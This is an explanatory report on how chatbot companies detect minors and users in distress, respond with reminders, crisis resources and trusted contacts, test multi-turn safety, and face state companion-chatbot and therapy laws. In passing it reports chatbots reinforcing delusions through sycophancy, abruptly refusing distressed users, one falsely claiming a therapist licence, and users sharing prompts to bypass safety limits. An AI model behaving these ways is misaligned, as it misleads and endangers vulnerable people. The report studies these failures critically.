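The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can easily give a false one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a second check that uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that in this mode the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Android Authority reports that the system defaults to the under-18 version when it can't determine a user's age group.

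An adult can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by verifying it, if verification is available for their account. This replaces one kind of scrutiny with another, because the user must send a live selfie or a photo of a government ID to a company called Persona. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder relays a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026 that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people, though the system may have improved since then. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who considered the age check an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's *An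 update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in total, so misclassifying 1% of adults would affect about 8 million people.

In later tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers from the child safety group posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after a tester gave an age of 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's history. But a plain statement of age is about as strong a clue as a conversation can provide, and a parent who saw ChatGPT acknowledge it might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

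Other companies are adopting similar methods. heise online's *Youth protection* reports that Anthropic planned to estimate from behaviour whether a Claude user is under 18. Since Claude is only for adults, an adult wrongly judged to be under 18 could lose access entirely.

### How distress detection works

A distress classifier is usually a language model that reads a message or conversation and scores how well it matches a description of, say, suicidal intent. The company chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine.

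OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's detailed guides to the signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance, which clinicians review. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that leads users to neglect real relationships or obligations. These guides describe what happens in a conversation, so OpenAI already responds to situations as well as applying a group rule to minors. Anthropic also uses automated detection for suicide risk, and has separate procedures for concerns that users or others report.

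Saha and colleagues cite an independent 2025 study in which the best of several moderation systems missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a doctor. ChatGPT offered one in 74% of cases. It also offered one for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed it. The test measured only the replies, so ChatGPT may have recognised some dangers without mentioning a resource. Still, the results show that a system can both miss real danger and raise false alarms.

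The same testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI told the group that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had not been linked that long, but others had, so the delay can't explain every failure.

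### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published what seem to be the latest available estimates of how often these signs appear. The last column applies them to a billion weekly users, roughly the figure Common Sense Media gives for September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week among 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
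| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The first row also mixes two definitions, because the share of users is based only on explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

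The yearly share could also be larger than the weekly share. It must be somewhere between 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because the signs are so rare that small differences in measurement matter a great deal. Anthropic has measured something similar in its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, the researchers identified vulnerability by circumstances, such as an acute crisis or a major life disruption, rather than by group. The Biggish reports that about one conversation in 300 showed such vulnerability.

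This is encouraging for the situational approach, but estimating a rate is easier than judging a person. In a study of 1.5 million conversations, false alarms and misses can partly cancel out, so the estimated rate can be close to correct even when the system has misread some individual users.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of those who aren't. These accuracy figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of any company's system. The share of flags that are correct is:

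prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The prevalence is the share of users who are really at risk. Here is what happens to a million users when the prevalence is 0.15%, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, and when it is 5%:

| | 0.15% at risk | 5% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 45,000 |
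| People missed | 150 | 5,000 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 83% |

At the lower prevalence, about seven of every eight flagged people are not at risk. The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but the first column has so many people without the problem that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the real cases.

The calculation gives a statistical reason to use groups as a starting assumption. If 5% of a clinic's patients are at risk, a flag from the clinic's chatbot is far more likely to be correct than the same flag on someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

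OpenAI's classifier may do better than this example. If the 0.15% is the share of users it flagged, then it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.15% of users, let alone 1%. With a specificity of 99.9%, about 57% of flags would be correct. But a company may use a lower flagging threshold when it wants to protect people than when it wants to count them.

A second check also helps. If another classifier of the same accuracy were run on the 11,335 flagged users and its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, 1,215 correct flags and about 100 false ones would remain, making 92% of flags correct. The number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because the second classifier may well wrongly flag the same dark song lyrics as the first.

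### What mistakes cost users

If the system fails to detect that a person is vulnerable, that person gets the ordinary reply. This may be harmless, or it may lead to a sympathetic conversation that delays a call for help. Someone like Rottenberg, who had told nobody else, may have no other chance of being noticed.

The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does with it. A helpline number at the end of a reply is a minor inconvenience to a novelist researching a death scene, but a locked account or a call to a parent does much more harm, particularly if the parent is abusive. Xu and colleagues therefore want the response to be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. If only 12% of flags are correct, a company can justify a gentle question but hardly a drastic intervention.

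Even mild responses lose their value when they are repeated. Common Sense Media suggests that a teenager who gets a crisis referral for questions about ADHD may have stopped reading referrals by the time they need one.

A correct flag can also cause harm if the system then breaks off the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and think it can discourage people from seeking help again. They draw on counselling theory and a few user reports, which make the harm plausible but don't show how common it is.

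### Privacy and profiling

Checking for vulnerability in every conversation means analysing every user, including the great majority who are not vulnerable. People who know this may avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the check would then miss people it is meant to find. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Flags may also lead to strangers reading private messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. In the example above, a billion users would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, OpenAI would need more than 23,000 full-time reviewers, and most of the messages they read would come from people who were not at risk.

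Xu and colleagues try to limit the intrusion with a rule of minimal inference, under which a system infers only what it needs for its next reply. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *Combodied Agents*, where systems would use sensors, wearable devices and long-term memory to model a person's changing state and predict how they will respond to help. In their example, an older adult misses a dose of medicine. A reminder is useful if the person forgot, but not if they are confused or have deliberately refused the drug, and a system with little information about them can't distinguish these cases.

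More information probably would make some responses better. Ding and colleagues also call for consent and for users to be able to correct the system's profile of them. But consent means less when a person is confused or desperate, and a detailed profile of when someone is vulnerable would be valuable to a company that wants to keep them chatting. For a general-purpose chatbot, inferring as little as possible about users is the better default. A clinic monitoring a consenting patient has a stronger case for collecting more.

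Xu and colleagues also want users to be able to dispute an assessment and have the system take their objection into account. That protects the novelist, but it can fail a user who is really ill. A Common Sense Media tester using a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but it also agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. An adult whom the system had misread would want that option, but for a child with early psychosis it could erase signs the system would need in a later conversation.

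## Changing the response with boundaries, breaks and human help

Detecting that a user is in trouble helps only if it improves the chatbot's response. Some safeguards apply to everyone from the first message. Others start only after a warning sign, and a few bring in another person.

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain and trauma researcher at the University of Haifa, proposed four safeguards in a 2025 *Nature* article, *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*:

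- Chatbots should keep reminding users that they are not human.
- They should flag language that suggests severe distress and direct the user to help.
- They should keep to conversational boundaries, which rule out simulated romance and discussions of suicide.
- Clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction should audit the systems for unsafe behaviour.

In Calcalist's *No one knows what’s going on between me and my ChatGPT*, Ben-Zion warns that relying on AI for emotional support could do more harm than good, especially for vulnerable young people. His first and third proposals are the most debatable, because reminders may hurt the loneliest users and a chatbot that won't discuss suicide may leave someone alone with suicidal thoughts.

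### Reminding users that it isn't human

A notice that the user is talking to an AI protects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, but few chatbot users seem to make that mistake. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a public policy with a chatbot. One group saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a disclosure that it was meant to persuade them, and a third saw neither. In the third group, 98% still knew it was a chatbot, and nearly 30% remembered seeing an AI label that they had not been shown.

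Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did make it less persuasive. A notice may therefore work better when it gives users new information, such as how the company behind a companion app profits from long conversations. But this is only a guess, since people discussing a policy for a study have little reason to be attached to the chatbot.

Ben-Zion wants chatbots to keep reminding users during the conversation that they aren't talking to a human. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society also want this in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, although they accept that most people know bots aren't human. New York and California already require some reminders.

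UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo that questions this approach. Like Chavan and colleagues, they point out that users who know a chatbot isn't human become attached anyway. Many confide in it because they expect no judgement, and confiding tends to strengthen a bond. A reminder could therefore deepen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. It could also make users lonelier if only the chatbot makes them feel supported.

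The two researchers also raise the more extreme possibility that reminding a user that the chatbot doesn't exist in this reality might encourage the user to think of leaving this reality to join it. They mention that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. The danger deserves attention, but the message doesn't show that a reminder played any part.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument against reminders is weakest for users who have come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, because saying nothing leaves that belief in place. It is stronger against timed notices, which may interrupt a lonely person while they are describing a bad day. A chatbot could instead say what it is at the start, answer honestly when someone asks, and correct users who seem to have forgotten. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to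 pause them.

### Limits on affection and role-play

Limits on how a model presents its relationship with users are meant to reduce emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains the model not to take part in romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. The model is also not supposed to encourage users of any age to depend on it or to have an exclusive relationship with it.

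In an example OpenAI published in October 2025, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply sets a boundary, and the question could reveal a problem such as bullying. But the model also says that it is glad the user enjoys its company and that it can be there at any time, so the style is still relational even though the message is about other people.

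Character.AI took a blunter approach in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A ban like this removes the risk of attachment on one platform if the company knows who is under 18. It also removes any comfort those users were getting, and some of them may move to a less careful app.

A second AI system could also check the companion's replies. Ben-Zion and colleagues built one called SHIELD, which looks for early signs of an unhealthy relationship rather than obvious dangers. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), they report that it reduced inappropriate behaviour by 50% to 79% while leaving 95% of appropriate exchanges intact. They call it a proof of concept that still needs real-world testing.

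Researchers at TU Dresden (2025) similarly propose a "Good Samaritan AI" that would warn users about dangerous patterns in their conversations and point them to support. They want it to be independent, which matters because a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to make its own monitoring lenient.

Some users will try to get around any of these limits. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) describe online communities that share prompts for bypassing safety restrictions, and argue that companies should stop presenting chatbots as companions and instead offer them as tools for tasks such as journaling, monitoring symptoms and learning about mental health. That would address the problem earlier than a filter does, although people also become attached to general-purpose chatbots that companies did not market as companions.

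### Disagreeing gently

Gentle disagreement is meant to keep a chatbot from reinforcing a delusion or a harmful plan. The chatbot acknowledges the user's feeling without accepting the claim that goes with it.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a terrified user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model replies that it takes their fear seriously, but that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It suggests naming five things the user can see and breathing slowly, and asks whether they would talk to a doctor, a therapist or a friend. This is much better than agreeing with the user, but at well over 200 words, the reply is a lot to read for someone who is panicking.

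It is harder for a chatbot to disagree with a user after agreeing for a while. Anthropic tested this in late 2025 by having its newer models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The company hadn't selected conversations in which the earlier replies were bad, so some may have needed little correction. Still, it concedes that all three have significant room for improvement.

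Anthropic thinks the scores reflect a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which did worst on the test. Yet when another AI played the user from the beginning, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower than an older model, Opus 4.1, on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A model that responds sensibly from the start of a conversation can therefore still struggle to correct one that has already gone wrong.

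### What a chatbot should remember

Memory can make a chatbot seem more like a friend and can also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that removing memory may do little about attachment. A fresh start could help more with delusions, as switching to a different chatbot seems to have helped Allan Brooks.

Forgetting is also risky, because a question that looks harmless can be alarming if the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise its replies.

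In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in cases where the danger emerged across several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model now replies safely. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of cases or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about people in serious trouble.

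The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If Maya, the bereaved 15-year-old, gradually gave up her friends for a chatbot, that would fall outside their scope.

### Suggesting a break

Break prompts are meant to reduce overuse, and they may also interrupt a long conversation before the chatbot's safeguards weaken. ChatGPT shows reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI says it particularly encourages teenagers to take them. OpenAI's announcements give no figures on how many people stop or whether they feel better afterward.

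Break reminders will probably have only modest effects. Users can dismiss them, and a timer goes off regardless of why someone is still there. In the experiment by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest users averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder aimed at very long sessions would miss many people whose dependence shows in other ways. A suggestion to step away could help someone in the third hour of discussing a faster-than-light engine, but would be a terrible reply to someone who had just mentioned suicide.

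### Showing crisis resources

Crisis resources are for users in immediate danger. When a separate detection system detects possible signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the Claude website shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that if the user dismisses the banner, it won't appear again for about two hours. The banner may also offer a safety plan from the non-profit Koko. The plan takes about five minutes to make and lists the person's warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact.

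Ni and Yang note that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, forbids replies that may encourage self-harm and sends users to crisis resources. They object to how this is done, because a chatbot that has been warm for an hour may switch to a script such as "I can't continue this conversation." Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* reports the same complaint from the psychiatrist John Torous, who says that chatbots usually tell a suicidal person, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else."

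Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who said, of being rejected by an AI after showing strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that standardised replies can spoil the sense of authenticity users want. These accounts show that canned messages can hurt, although people who felt rejected have more reason to write about it than people who called the number they were given.

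A banner partly answers this objection because it shows the helpline number beside the conversation and lets Claude keep talking. Anthropic also accepts false alarms, saying it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

Claude had mixed results in an outside test by Common Sense Media (2026), which used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, who are not supposed to use Claude. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and it held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media also found that Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else. It advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

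The biggest unknown is what happens after a user sees the number. Anthropic cites research showing that crisis counselling reduces distress, but this doesn't show that banners work, since a banner helps only if the person gets in touch.

### Alerting someone the user trusts

A message to a friend can reach someone who won't call a helpline. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which extends the alerts it already offered to parents of teenagers:

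1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no quotations from the chat.

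This design avoids several problems with automatic alerts. The user chooses the contact in advance, so an abusive parent needn't be involved, and a human check should stop many false alarms. Warning the user first also gives them a chance to contact that person themselves.

Those same choices limit its reach. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from the people closest to them, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may never name a contact. Others may stop confiding once they learn that reviewers can read the conversation. An hour is also too long to wait in an emergency, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not a crisis service. OpenAI has published no results showing whether contacts check in or the feature helps.

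Calling the police would be quicker but far more intrusive. In 2025 OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. It does allow referrals when reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

### Handing the user to a person

Giving a user a helpline number is a referral, and the user still has to make contact. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines, which protects privacy but means the user must explain everything again to a stranger. In a handover, the system would help the user reach a person and stay until someone answered. Singh and Garofalo want platforms to route users in real time to local crisis lines, community clinics and licensed professionals. They also want a record of each risk the system detected and what it tried in response, so that independent reviewers can find failures.

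Ni and Yang's Compassionate Completion Standard is the most detailed proposal for the conversation itself. Under it, the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis occurs. If it detects danger, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings and says in plain language that a safety rule applies. It offers two to four options, such as writing to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and asks what might make that easier. It tells the user that the limit comes from its design and isn't their fault. Before finishing, it checks that the user agrees with the plan.

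Ni and Yang base this hypothesis on counselling theory and haven't tested it. Some of their sample wording seems unwise. Asking a desperate person how they feel about the chatbot's safety rules makes the rules the focus of the conversation. Telling the person they can "keep building on what's working" when they return may encourage dependence. The sequence is also too slow for a medical emergency. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance, and the chatbot should say so in its first sentence.

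Suppose the student who failed the chemistry test writes a few weeks later, "I can't see the point of being here any more. You're the only one I can tell."

A cold refusal might be, "I'm unable to discuss this topic. Please contact a crisis line." It contains the right advice and doesn't encourage suicide. But the student, who has just told someone for the first time, isn't asked what they meant or given a reason to try again with a person.

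A chatbot offering unlimited comfort might write, "I'm so glad you told me. I'll stay with you all night, and you never have to explain yourself to anyone else." The student may feel much better, but the chatbot hasn't asked about suicide, and its last sentence makes it less likely that another person will find out.

In a warm handover, the chatbot might reply, "I'm glad you told me. It sounds like a terrible night. Are you thinking about killing yourself? I'm an AI, so I can't come over or check on you tomorrow, and you deserve someone who can. Would you rather call a helpline or wake your roommate? I can help you work out what to say first."

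The third reply is nearly as kind as the second, but it also asks the question that the other two leave out and is honest about what the chatbot can't do. It can still fail if the helpline is busy or the student refuses both options. The chatbot should then stay in the conversation and keep trying. Anthropic has made a similar choice. Claude can end some abusive conversations, but Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* reports that the company has told it not to when users may harm themselves or others.

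### Why a single reply is a poor test

The simplest safety test is to send a model one worrying message and grade the answer. This can check whether the model recognises an obvious crisis but can't show what happens after two hours of conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for help losing weight. Advice on diet and exercise is fine for most people but harmful for someone who has described an eating disorder, so a grader needs the earlier messages to judge the reply.

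Longer tests are also harder for the model because it treats its earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. If the earlier replies were too agreeable, the next one probably will be too.

Anthropic's results for conversations about suicide and self-harm depend heavily on the test used. The table gives the share of replies or conversations that were appropriate.

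| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly risky message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversation taken over midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

All three models score almost perfectly on the first test, but the other two tests show that Opus 4.1 had serious problems. The tests use different scenarios, so the falling scores don't measure how quickly one conversation goes wrong, and Opus 4.5 did better on the third test than on the second. Anthropic has since released newer models.

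Even a long test can be too easy if its script is fixed, because the user's next message stays the same however the model replies. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it explained that it had made such scripts harder by filling very long conversations with bad replies from past models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and keeps pushing the model. The grader checks every reply, whereas the older tests checked only the last.

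Testing with simulated users, the newer method, revealed a problem that the standard self-harm test missed. On the standard test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, almost the same as the 0.937 of the model it replaced. With simulated users, it scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the earlier model, so the share of unsafe replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a ten-reply conversation would have risen from about 28% to 65% (1 − 0.967^10 and 1 − 0.901^10).

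OpenAI chose these cases because they were difficult, so ordinary conversations should go much better. It saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and it released the model while still investigating why the two results differed. That may have been reasonable, but if the failures are rare, a brief trial with real users might contain few of them, so the tests with simulated users were the better warning.

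### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

The most detailed figures on whether safeguards improve replies come from OpenAI's October 2025 update. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, analysed replies and rated more than 1,800 of them. The first two columns of figures below show how often an automated grader judged that GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in difficult conversations. The last column compares the updated model with the older GPT-4o, based on the clinicians' ratings.

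| Topic | Before the update | After the update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real use fell by 65% for the first two topics and by about 80% for emotional reliance. In a separate set of long and difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it estimated the new model's reliability at over 95%.

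The improvement is probably real, since it appears in both the clinicians' ratings and the grader's results. But the grader's results show failures on emotional reliance falling from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while the clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies. The comparisons used different older models, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to grade it, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned the guides.

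The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so no single score can define a good reply. None of these tests measured whether users later slept, called someone or felt better.

OpenAI began publishing separate scores for teenagers in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders, again in deliberately hard cases. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done better in all six categories it tests for under-18s, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

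Newer models aren't always safer. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt on its own website had largely fixed this. Its tests of the later Mythos 5.1 had mixed results, and it again found that safety instructions in the system prompt helped. A company can change a system prompt in an afternoon, which is useful in an emergency. But companies that build apps on the model write their own system prompts, and a companion app could leave the safety instructions out.

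## Laws on mental health and companion chatbots

Since 2025, a growing number of laws, mostly from American states, have restricted chatbot makers. Some cover chatbots that offer therapy, others cover chatbots that can act as companions, and the strictest protect only children. Most do little to protect adults who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

### Who may offer therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest therapy laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

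Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act lists "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" among the forms of therapeutic communication, but only in a clinical or professional setting. A psychologist in Chicago therefore can't give a patient a chatbot like Therabot, even if the psychologist reads every conversation, although the patient can still confide in ChatGPT at home.

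The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot can't provide peer support, which the Act limits to people with experience of mental illness or addiction. Its maker could argue that it is self-help material, but the Act doesn't make clear whether interactive material qualifies.

Nevada's law took effect in July 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), it bars companies from offering AI designed to do the work of a mental health professional, or claiming that an AI system can do that work. Professionals can't use AI to treat patients directly, but NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide for social workers, says they can use it for assistance.

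Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that the law applies if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can provide therapy. The supplier must disclose any advertising and may not sell identifiable health information. It must also tell users they are talking to AI, including whenever they ask. A supplier accused of unlawful practice can defend itself by showing it followed a written safety policy. The policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company tests it.

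| State | What triggers the law | Main exemption or defence | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy without a licensed professional conducting it | Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Offering AI designed for professional mental health care, or claiming it can provide such care | Tools that assist a professional without treating patients | $15,000 |
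| Utah | A chatbot that a reasonable person would think can provide therapy | A written safety policy that the supplier follows | $2,500 |

In Illinois, the state's licensing department can impose the civil penalty after a hearing. Utah's penalty is an administrative fine (Utah Legislature, 2025), and the state can also go to court.

Tennessee has a narrower rule that has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rule would cover the Character.AI therapist that falsely claimed a licence, but it might not cover a character that made no such claim and gave a user a plan for stopping antidepressants.

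Rules that depend on a company's claims are fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator can read the advertisement, but companies can easily avoid them by not making those claims. The woman who mistook a companion chatbot's nightly questions for medical care did so although no one had told her it was therapy. Utah's test comes closest to fitting her situation because it considers what a user would reasonably believe.

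### What companion chatbots must do for everyone

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and voice assistants.

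Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will show how often helpline notices appeared, but not how many people called. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

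New York's 2025 law has a narrower definition. To count as a companion under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

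Operators in New York must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell every user, at the start and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation lasting a year.

Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by June 2026, although it names only eleven. All of them require crisis referrals and some kind of reminder that the user is talking to AI. The referral rules in Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders, while those in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to others. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

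Some of these laws are not yet in force. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and Nebraska's takes effect in July 2027. Oregon's will let users sue for $1,000 per violation.

### Stricter rules for children

California and New York passed laws in 2026 that go much further for users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

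According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
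- praising the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern

By default, the chatbot can't build up a memory of the child across conversations or send push notifications. A child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's.

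When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's law requires the chatbot operator to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. The operator shouldn't notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger, for example because the parent is abusive. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators must alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm.

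Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The law exempts chatbots that colleges provide only for education and those that employers provide only to staff.

Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many companion apps, whose users may need the protection most. There may also be a gap in protection for minors in early 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including a reminder every three hours, but the rules that replace them don't start until July.

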